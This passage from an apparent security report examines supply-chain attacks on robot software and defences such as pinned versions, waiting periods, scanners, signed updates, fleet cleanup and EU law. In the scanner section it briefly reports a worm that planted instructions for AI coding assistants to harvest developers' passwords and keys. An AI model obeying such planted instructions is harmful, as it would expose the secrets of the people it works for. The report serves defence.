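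Debian's progress is the most relevant to robots because Ubuntu is derived from Debian. Debian says that most packages in its development version are reproducible under fixed conditions, but that the distribution as a whole is not. According to Debian's *Reproducible builds*, rebuild results will influence which packages move from the development version to testing. A package that nobody can reproduce may therefore be held up before it reaches most users.

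### Fixing exact versions

A lock file lists the exact version of every package that a program uses. It should also include a checksum of each file, so that the installer rejects any file whose contents have changed, even if its version number has not.

Pinning dependencies to exact versions protects existing users from a malicious new release, as it did for about half of LiteLLM installations. ROS packages seldom specify dependency versions, at least in the ROS 1 distribution that Kolak and colleagues studied.

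Pinning a dependency to a version label is weaker than pinning it to its exact contents, because an attacker can point the label at different code, as happened in the tj-actions case. In May 2026 someone did the same to four translation packages for the web framework Laravel. StepSecurity found that the attacker had rewritten every version label in all four, including 502 in one package.

Many projects therefore identify build steps by a commit hash, a long string computed from the contents. Attackers got around this in March 2026, during the Trivy campaign. GitHub lets copies of a project share code with the original, so malicious code from a copy can appear to belong to the official project. According to The Hacker News' *Supply Chain Security*, the attackers made their code look like part of GitHub's checkout tool and labelled it a security fix. A project that used that hash to identify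 the step would have received the attackers' code, and the hash would still have matched.

Automatic updates can also undo the protection. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes update tools that replaced a safe hash with a malicious one during the same campaign. Thousands of projects let such tools merge their own changes, so a new version can run without anyone reviewing it.

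### Waiting before an update

A waiting period stops an installer from accepting a new release for several days, in the hope that someone else finds any malicious code first. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary update. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which several popular packages were clean again within hours. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports a smaller review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks had exposure windows shorter than a week.

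Both reviews probably overstate the benefit of waiting, because they can include only attacks that somebody discovered. Attacks on well-known packages also tend to be found sooner, since more people are watching those packages.

The earlier formula for picking up a tainted version needs only a small change. If a machine waits w days, it cannot install the tainted version during the first w days of the exposure window T. The chance of installing it is then

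P = 1 − exp(−(T − w)/τ) if T is longer than w, and zero otherwise,

where τ is again the average time between updates. The table shows the effect of waiting a week.

| Exposure window | Hourly server, no wait | Hourly server, one week's wait | Monthly robot, no wait | Monthly robot, one week's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, as for axios | 95% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 35 days, as for XZ Utils | Almost certain | Almost certain | 69% | 61% |
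| 1 year | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Waiting a week would have avoided the axios attack, but it makes almost no difference against a package whose malicious code stays hidden for a year. John Strand, a security consultant quoted by ReversingLabs, makes this objection, citing XZ, and also thinks the delay would cause too much friction in software development. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in September 2026, after an attack on a Rust package, that waiting was probably the best defence available. Strand and Willison are largely talking about different attackers. Waiting works well against thieves who need many victims quickly, but a patient saboteur can keep the code inactive until the delay has passed.

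Waiting a week to install new releases would probably still work if most users did it, because outside researchers examine releases without using them in a product, as they seem to have done with TanStack. Some attacks would take longer to find, though, because there would be fewer early users to notice them. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom may have noticed the malware only because they had installed it.

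The larger drawback is that fixes arrive later too. In this model, a machine installs a fix w + τ after its release, on average. A week's wait raises this average from one hour to about seven days for the hourly server, and from 30 to 37 days for the monthly robot. The added delay is a week in both cases, but waiting helps a robot maker most when applied to its build servers, which update often and hold valuable keys.

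AI makes that delay more dangerous. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in open-source software, as well as 18 real ones. AI systems have become much more capable since then. Attackers can also compare a fixed version with the previous one to learn what was wrong, then attack machines that don't have the fix yet.

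Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. This is a sensible compromise if the exception depends on a published warning about a known flaw. But a developer who skips the wait because the release notes mention a security fix could be fooled, since the Trivy attackers used that description.

### Scanners and AI

Automated scanners look for suspicious behaviour in packages, such as reading password files or running hidden code. *Bad Snakes*, a 2023 study of PyPI by Duc-Ly Vu and colleagues, found that three existing tools raised false alarms on 15% to 97% of harmless packages. PyPI's administrators told the researchers that even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be too high. Stricter settings reduced the false alarms but made the tools miss too much malware to be useful.

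PyPI now receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a 15% false-positive rate would produce more than 100 false alarms daily from new projects alone. Instead, outside researchers scan packages, check the results and report malicious packages. PyPI can automatically take a package offline after reports from trusted researchers, as it did with Telnyx.

Language models do much better in tests. In a study presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2025, Nusrat Zahan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 5,115 npm packages, 2,180 of them malicious. When GPT-4 flagged a package as malicious, it was right 99% of the time. The study's combined accuracy score implies that GPT-4 detected about 95% of the malicious packages and raised false alarms on roughly 0.7% of the others. Newer models may well do better.

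Even with these rates, the scanner could be hard for a robot company to use. Suppose the libraries it uses have 1,000 new versions a month and one version in 100,000 is tainted (both numbers are invented). The scanner would raise about seven false alarms a month. A tainted version would arrive about once every eight years, and staff would have looked into roughly 700 false alarms by then. They might dismiss the real one too, unless someone had time to read the code each time.

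The test also used known malware, most of which was probably written to steal something. Code that sabotages a robot may look quite different, because it can double a speed, or return a zero as Sharp7Extend did, without opening a network connection or reading a password. Datadog warns that scanners such as its own GuardDog can recognise only the signs their rules describe.

Attackers also use AI. *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (The Hacker News, February 2026) describes a worm with a component that could use a language model on the victim's computer to rewrite the worm's code, changing names and structure so that scanners would no longer recognise it. The component was switched off in the versions researchers found. The worm also planted instructions for AI coding assistants to collect passwords and keys from the developer's files.

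The attack's second stage waited 48 to 96 hours after installation, so a three-day waiting period might end before that stage had run on all the early victims' machines. However, the first stage stole credentials immediately and could have revealed the attack sooner.

Other malware evades scanners by checking where it is running. On 3 December 2026 The Hacker News reported eight PyPI packages whose malicious code unlocked only if the victim's program had loaded another specific library. A scanner that ran the package alone would have missed this code. Attackers could use the same method against robots.

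AI probably helps attackers most by making ordinary work easier. A model can write a useful package with good documentation, or help an attacker revise malicious code until it passes public scanners. Defenders can also have a model read every change. The volunteer who found a disguised batch of Arch packages did this with a small model. For a lone maintainer, model review may be the closest available substitute for a second reviewer.

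### Defences compared by route

The table shows how well each defence, if used properly, works against the main routes into a library. The ratings are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Defence | Trusted helper turns malicious (XZ) | Stolen publishing token (LiteLLM) | Hijacked build (Ultralytics, TanStack) | Abandoned package adopted (AUR) | New or lookalike package (Sharp7Extend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
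| Second reviewer | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Provenance record | Partly | Yes, if users require one | Only with isolated builds | No | Only if it claims a false origin |
| Independent rebuild | No | Yes, if the package differs from its source | Yes | No | No |
| Exact versions with checksums | Until the next upgrade | Until the next upgrade | Until the next upgrade | Until the next upgrade | No |
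| One week's wait | Rarely | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Automated scanner | Rarely | Often | Often | Often | Sometimes |

An attack by a trusted helper who turns malicious is the hardest kind to stop, and it is also the kind to which ROS packages with one maintainer are most exposed. There are more chances to catch attacks that come by other routes. A robot maker could block many of those with lock files and a waiting period before adopting new releases, without asking its libraries' maintainers to change anything.

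### What ROS projects have adopted

Open Robotics' *Package Quality Categories* defines five quality levels for ROS packages. Level 1, for packages that working robots need, requires a policy of peer review for every change, along with tests and a procedure for reporting security flaws. ROS's *rcl Quality Declaration* claims this level for rcl, part of the common core of ROS 2.

Open Robotics gives Nav2, the warehouse robot's navigation software, as an example of a Level 2 package. Level 2 does not require peer review, though Nav2's maintainers may still review every change. Nobody enforces or checks the claims at any level. The rules also exempt most tools used only during the build, although attackers used such a tool in the tj-actions case.

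Under Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a person who reports a security flaw can normally expect an answer within two business days and should keep the flaw secret until a fix is available or 90 days have passed. The policy covers the common ROS 2 packages, so it probably doesn't cover a volunteer's laser driver, though the security team may help the reporter find the right contact.

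The secrecy makes sense for an accidental flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. If a package is tainted, the attacker already knows, and users need a warning at once. The policy has no separate procedure for tainted packages, but it lets the team change its normal release process to protect users.

Pinning exact versions is difficult with the main ROS repository, which keeps only the latest version of each package. In *Keep multiple verisons of the same package in the PPA*, a user complained that this had repeatedly kept them from going back to an older version after a bug, so their company had to publish its own copies. A maker that wants to keep installing a version it has tested generally has to do the same.

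ROS snapshots offer a partial solution. Open Robotics saves a copy of the repository after each round of releases and originally promised to keep it for at least six months. *Announcing ROS snapshot repositories* (early 2019) called the service a preview and advised against using it on production robots until it was more stable. One user later reported that it had helped a great deal in building a production system. Snapshots do not receive security fixes or pin the versions of the Ubuntu packages that ROS depends on.

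Pixi, a package manager from the company prefix.dev, creates a lock file that records the exact version of every package. *Pixi* (2025), a paper about the tool, criticises system installers such as APT for not guaranteeing that an installation can be repeated exactly. prefix.dev's *Pixi for Robotics* explains how to install ROS 2 Humble with a lock file. The ROS packages come from RoboStack, a separate project that compiles ROS for installers like Pixi, so a maker that switches to Pixi has to trust RoboStack's build process instead of the ROS build farm.

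The forum post *Pixi as a co-official way of installing ROS on Linux* proposes giving Pixi official status. According to prefix.dev, Open Robotics has announced that Pixi will be part of its strategy, for reasons of accessibility and ease of use, not security.

Canonical checks code in the ROS distributions covered by its extended maintenance service. Its *Security vulnerability audits in ROS ESM* describes a process in which engineers investigate the results of automated scans and test fixes before release. The scans mainly look for accidental flaws, but an engineer reading suspicious code might also notice something planted there.

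Maintainers' credentials are a weaker point because ROS recommends using a non-expiring GitHub token for releases, the kind of stored secret that Trusted Publishing is meant to replace.

There is no sign that Open Robotics publishes provenance records for packages from the ROS build farm, or that anyone regularly tests whether those packages are reproducible. The ROS forum's security category lists 30 discussions dated between January 2020 and September 2026, and none has either subject in its title. This evidence is limited because such work could be under way elsewhere. Reproducible Builds tests a ROS 2 package, but Debian compiles and distributes that package itself, so the result does not show whether the build farm's packages are reproducible. For now, a robot maker that wants an independent check on the build farm's packages probably has to compile them itself.

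## Containing and removing tainted code in a fleet

A robot maker should expect some tainted code to get past its checks. It can prepare by restricting what each program on the robot may do, rejecting commands that make no physical sense, and sending new software to a few robots before the rest. It also needs a way to find and remove the code, which usually takes longer with robots than with office computers.

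### Nodes with few rights

The warehouse robot's detector node needs to read camera pictures, use the graphics processor and publish a list of objects. It doesn't need the internet or the robot's update settings. On Linux, the maker can run the node under its own account and block nearly everything else. AppArmor, a security tool that comes with Ubuntu, can limit the node to certain files and devices, and firewall rules can stop it from contacting other computers. A tainted image decoder in that node could still delete a person from the list, but it couldn't send pictures out or read the maker's cloud password.

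The maker could also run the decoder as a separate program that receives a compressed picture and returns a decoded one. Malicious code in the decoder could no longer edit the list of people directly. It would have to falsify the picture, for example by repeating an old view of the empty aisle.

Separating programs slows them somewhat, because they have to copy large images to each other. ROS 2 developers often avoid the copying by loading several nodes into one process, as Nav2's standard launch files do. These nodes share memory, so a tainted library in one can alter the others. Developers also often give a robot's container full access to the hardware and network so that cameras and ROS messages work immediately, but such a container confines very little.

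These restrictions complement Secure ROS 2, which controls topics but not files or devices.

### Commands that make no physical sense

A plausibility check compares a message with what the robot or its surroundings could physically do. Suppose the planner sends 20 speed commands a second and the robot should accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². Two consecutive commands should differ by at most 0.05 m/s, so a checker can reject a sudden jump from 1 to 2 m/s. But malicious code that raised the speed in small steps could go from 1 to 2 m/s in one second without breaking this rule. The checker would also need the speed limit for that part of the warehouse to catch this.

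The same idea works for detections. If the robot and a person approach each other at 2 m/s each, the distance between them shrinks by about 13 cm between pictures at 30 pictures a second. Someone 3 m away can't vanish in that time unless something hides them. But real detectors sometimes miss people. If this one missed a visible person in one picture out of 1,000, a checker that reacted to every miss would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds while someone was in view. Waiting for three misses in a row would reduce that to about one in 386 days of continuous viewing, if the misses were independent. They usually aren't, because a person who is hard to recognise in one picture is often hard to recognise in the next.

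Malicious code could also leave a person off the detector's list from the start, so that nobody ever vanishes from it. Comparing the list with the laser scanner's readings would help. If the laser detects an object that is on neither the map nor the list, the robot can slow down until it has more data.

The checker has to run outside the node it checks, preferably on separate hardware, or the tainted library may be able to switch it off. It also needs at least one measurement that the library can't falsify. The automatic checks in the Franka arm experiment failed largely because the attacker controlled the data they examined. Robot developers are still experimenting with such tools. RoboShield, announced on Open Robotics' forum in July 2026, watches ROS 2 network messages from outside the robot's nodes.

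### A few robots first

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines grounded flights and some hospitals and banks could not serve people.

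A faulty update, rather than an attack, caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update made the company's program try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item. Many machines crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows programs were back online ten days later.

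CrowdStrike did not release this kind of update in stages because it regarded the file as configuration data, not code. A robot maker could easily make the same mistake with a new map, a set of traffic rules or a retrained detector, any of which can change how 2,000 robots move. CrowdStrike now releases these updates to one group of machines at a time, pausing after each, and lets customers choose when they receive them.

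A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because the machines crashed at once. Planted code can be less obvious. Suppose a maker tries a new image on 20 robots for a week. If the code has a 1% chance of visibly acting on each robot each day, the chance of seeing it on at least one robot is 1 − exp(−20 × 7 × 0.01), or 75%. If the daily chance is 0.1%, this falls to 13%. The trial would not catch code set to activate on a date next month.

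The first group should include robots from several customer sites, if the customers agree, because code aimed at one customer would stay inactive in the maker's own test hall. Even then, staging helps against a patient attacker mainly by delaying the update, since the tainted library may become publicly known before it reaches the remaining 1,980 robots.

### Updates that survive a stolen key

If one key signs all of a maker's updates, anyone who steals it can send malicious images to the whole fleet. LWN explains that a key used for every update has to be on the build farm, where an intruder may find it. In the 2019 break-in, the intruder could have found the ROS key this way.

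The Update Framework (TUF) divides the key's job among four roles. The root role specifies which keys the others may use. The targets role signs the list of files that clients may install, with their sizes and checksums. The release role (called "snapshot" in newer versions) signs a statement of which lists belong together, and the timestamp role regularly confirms which release is the latest. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, by TUF's designers (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), analyzes what a thief who could also answer a client's update requests would gain from stealing each role's keys.

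| Stolen role | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until other signed files expire |
| Release | Nothing without another role |
| Targets | Nothing without other roles |
| Timestamp and release | Hide updates and offer files that don't belong together |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Install malicious software and replace the other keys |

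The root key is the only key whose theft alone defeats the system, so its owners should keep it offline and use it rarely. Samuel and colleagues expect some projects to automate the timestamp and release roles and store those keys less securely. If an intruder steals both from one server, the system's protection depends only on the targets key.

Each role can require several signatures. Suppose the root role needs two out of three keys, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is

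3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

compared with 1% for a single key. The maker can also lose one key without being locked out. But if all three keys are on the same computer, the thefts aren't independent and the extra signatures add almost nothing.

An attacker without any keys could still try to send a robot a genuine old image that contains a known flaw. A client of The Update Framework (TUF) records the version of the signed files it last received and rejects older ones. The files also expire, so a client that receives the same ones for too long can detect a problem. TUF's *Security* points out that this can't force an update through a blocked connection, but the client should at least detect the problem.

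Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two servers, an Image repository and a Director. People sign the available software in the Image repository, ideally with offline keys, and the automated Director selects what each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer accepts an image only if the signed information from both servers matches. A thief with only the Director's key could tell the warehouse robot to install a bad combination of genuine images but couldn't add a malicious image. Uptane's standard also recommends numbering releases so that this thief couldn't return the robot to an older version.

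Small computers that check only the Director's signature are less protected. Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues write in *Uptane* that someone who steals the Director's keys can install anything on these computers if the vehicle's main computer is also compromised. A tainted library may already have compromised that main computer. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* adds that the small computers have no truly secure way to revoke a stolen key.

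Neither system protects robots if the maker unknowingly signs a tainted image, and the ROS signature has the same limit. The checksums match, the version is new and the metadata from both Uptane servers is consistent, so each robot installs the image as designed. Samuel and colleagues assume that the publisher's internal processes are secure, and the Uptane standard excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the build system. More signatures would help only if one of the signers made an additional check, such as rebuilding the image independently.

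### Removing the code from 2,000 robots

In an invented example, the maker has 2,000 robots in 40 warehouses and learns on a Friday evening that a recent ZeroMQ release contains planted code. The warning might come from the library's maintainers, a security company or a public database such as OSV. The maker needs someone on duty who can act on it that night.

That person first searches the software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of the components and their versions in each system image. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. A good SBOM shows within minutes which images contain the tainted release, and the maker's installation records show which robots have run those images. Robots that have since moved to another version still count as affected, because the code may have left something behind.

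An incomplete SBOM can give false reassurance. One that covers only the packages the maker chose directly would list Nav2 but omit ZeroMQ, which Nav2 brings in indirectly. Tools that read only the package manager's records can also miss a library that a developer copied into the source code or one bundled inside a Python package. Searching the image for the tainted file's checksum helps, but it misses copies compiled differently.

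Next the maker has to decide whether to stop the robots. If the code only steals passwords, it may be enough to disconnect the robots from the internet and let them keep working. If it can move a robot, and especially if the main computer can reach the safety controller, the robots should stop. On the first evening nobody may know what the code does, which is a good reason to stop the robots or keep people out of the aisles. The maker shouldn't rely entirely on a stop order sent through the infected software. Staff at each site can wait until a robot is clear of people and loads, then press its emergency stop. Two or three robots should stay untouched and disconnected so investigators can examine the code.

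The maker then builds a clean image, on a new build server if the old one ran the tainted release. The maker should replace the robot's whole image, not only the tainted package. Many robots keep two copies of their system so that they can return to the old one if an update fails. The old copy may also be infected, so the maker has to overwrite both. Protection against installing old versions can also block a clean image. If the last clean image is number 11 and the tainted one is number 12, the robots will reject number 11 until the maker republishes it as number 13.

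Malicious code with full control of the robot could report the update as installed without installing it. A technician may therefore have to start the robot from a separate drive, unless its hardware can check the software image before anything else runs.

Operators should revoke stolen credentials immediately but issue new ones only to clean robots, or the malicious code could steal those too. Overlooking even one stolen credential can cause serious damage, as Aqua Security found with Trivy. The credentials to replace include Wi-Fi passwords, cloud tokens and Secure ROS 2 certificates, as well as the key for signing fleet updates if the tainted release ran on the build server.

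Finally, the maker verifies the result. Under Uptane, each computer in a vehicle signs a report of what it has installed, and the Director compares the report with what it sent. This catches failed updates, and robots that haven't reported should count as infected. An infected robot may send a false report, so the maker can also read the storage of some robots from outside. If 20 of the 2,000 were still infected, checking 100 at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, technicians would have to check about 280.

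### Robots out of reach

An update can take months to reach a whole fleet because some robots may be in storage, on a ship or behind a customer's firewall. If 2,000 robots fetch updates independently and at random times, every 30 days on average, about 736 will still have the tainted image after 30 days and 100 after 90. The maker can speed this up by pushing the update to the robots, but only to those it can contact. It may also need each customer's permission, since a warehouse that owns its robots can refuse to stop them during the December rush.

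A change to a robot's movement can also require new safety tests. Replacing one ZeroMQ release with a clean one shouldn't affect the braking distance, and if the safety controller stays the same, the maker has a good case for limited testing. An update that also includes a new planner or a new version of ROS is harder to justify without repeating the risk assessment. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* warns that software updates may affect whether a machine still meets the rules. A maker in a hurry should therefore change as little as possible, which is easier if it has kept the exact components of the previous image.

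Removing tainted code also requires a clean package to install in its place, and ROS releases official fixes only for supported distributions. ROS's *Distributions* gives the end-of-support dates for ROS 2, and ROS's notice to its users gives the date for ROS 1.

| Distribution | Released | End of support |
|---|---|---|
| Noetic, the last of ROS 1 | May 2020 | 31 May 2025 |
| Iron | May 2023 | 4 December 2024 |
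| Kilted | May 2025 | December 2026 |
| Humble | May 2022 | May 2027 |
| Jazzy | May 2024 | May 2029 |
| Lyrical | May 2026 | May 2031 |

Humble is the most pressing case because it accounted for 49% of all ROS downloads in October 2025, according to Open Robotics, and will lose support in May 2027. Some makers will probably be late to move off it, as they were with ROS 1. A number of users reported that they had not known ROS 1 support was ending, and a commenter under *ROS News for the Week of April 14th, 2025* (2025) wrote that quite a few products still depended on ROS 1.

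An unsupported ROS distribution no longer receives official releases, so a newly tainted version can't arrive that way. But if planted code is already there when support ends, or an old package turns out to be dangerous, the robot's owner has to compile a replacement or pay someone to do it. Moving to a newer distribution is a large job. ROS doesn't guarantee that nodes from different distributions can communicate, so a maker can't safely count on upgrading a robot's nodes in stages.

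### What the law requires of makers

Three EU laws now give robot makers duties that bear directly on tainted code. The dates differ, and some of them have caused confusion.

| Law | Date | Who or what it covers from then |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers, including for products already sold |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Products sold after that date |
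| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Machines newly placed on the market |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Makers' new products, and open-source stewards |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker must report a flaw that attackers are exploiting or a severe security incident. TechTarget lists the introduction of malicious code into a product among the severe incidents, so a tainted library in the warehouse robot would almost certainly qualify. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the maker must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a severe incident is due within a month of that notification, and one on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

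The Act's main duties for makers are to design products securely and to handle flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Makers must also check the third-party components they use, including free ones, and tell a component's maintainers about any flaw they find. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

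Two of the Act's rules suit robotics poorly. The Act requires an SBOM but only for top-level dependencies, so this robot's SBOM could legally leave out ZeroMQ. A robot sold in December 2027 would also need security support until at least December 2032, about 19 months after Lyrical's support ends. Its maker would have to change distributions or maintain the old packages itself.

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and deals with physical safety. It requires makers to protect safety-related software against deliberate corruption, and a machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. Baker McKenzie notes that machines placed on the market before 20 January 2027 stay under the old rules.

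In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups proposed delaying the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act. IBF Solutions reported that the technical standard for protection against corruption was running late, which made the request more reasonable. There is no sign that the EU granted the delay. It amended the regulation in July 2026, but Northern Ireland Assembly papers describe that change as a way to fit in requirements from the AI Act, and still give 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

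Under the Product Liability Directive, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, according to Lexaris' copy of the text. Reed Smith adds that a failure to supply security updates can be a defect and that makers can't exclude their liability by contract. A maker also can't reduce what it owes merely because an attacker contributed to the harm. Many countries allow a maker to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the robot, but courts have yet to settle how that defence applies to code planted in a library.

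This directive covers people but not companies' business losses, so a worker injured by the robot could claim under it, while the warehouse would have to rely on its contract for damaged racks and lost orders. Each EU country must also write the directive into its own law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third had published drafts, so some will probably miss the deadline.

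The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Its rules depend on the product and the customer, and a warehouse robot could fall outside most of them. The Food and Drug Administration has required an SBOM for new connected medical devices, including many surgical robots, since 2023. Makers of home robots must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Federal agencies used to require a security statement from software suppliers, but in January 2026 the White House budget office left that choice to each agency. Injury claims mostly fall under state law, and courts disagree about whether software alone is a product.

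### Open-source developers' objections

The European Commission's first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2022, alarmed open-source developers because it exempted free software only outside "commercial activity", a term that could include charging for technical support. A volunteer who maintained a laser driver and accepted occasional payment feared having the same duties as a robot company. In an open letter in April 2023, the Eclipse Foundation and other organisations warned that the law would discourage open-source development. The Python Software Foundation worried that it could be held responsible for every package on PyPI, although it earned nothing from the products that used them.

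Under the Act's final text, accepting donations without seeking a profit isn't commercial activity, hosting a package doesn't by itself make the host a supplier, and people who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. The volunteer is therefore exempt unless they start selling the driver. The Product Liability Directive has a similar exemption, as heise online's *EU directive* reports, but a robot maker that builds in the free driver is liable for it.

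The Act created a category with lighter obligations for foundations, the open-source steward, which is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Open Robotics seems to fit that description. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it can't be fined. According to ENISA, its reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027, although TechTarget gives September 2026 for stewards as well. These duties cover severe incidents on the systems a steward provides for development, so Open Robotics would probably have to report another break-in at the ROS build farm within 24 hours.

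Security experts raised a different objection in 2023. They feared that reporting exploited flaws before a fix existed would give governments a collection of usable attacks, which could then leak. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but let the first national team to receive a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases. In those cases, ENISA initially gets only part of the information. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the first team still receives the details.

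The Act does little about the shortage of maintainers. Makers must check their components, and the cheapest way may be to send the volunteer a long questionnaire. The volunteer can ignore it, but the maker still needs an answer. The maker could pay for a security review or assign one of its own engineers to help maintain the driver, but neither is compulsory.
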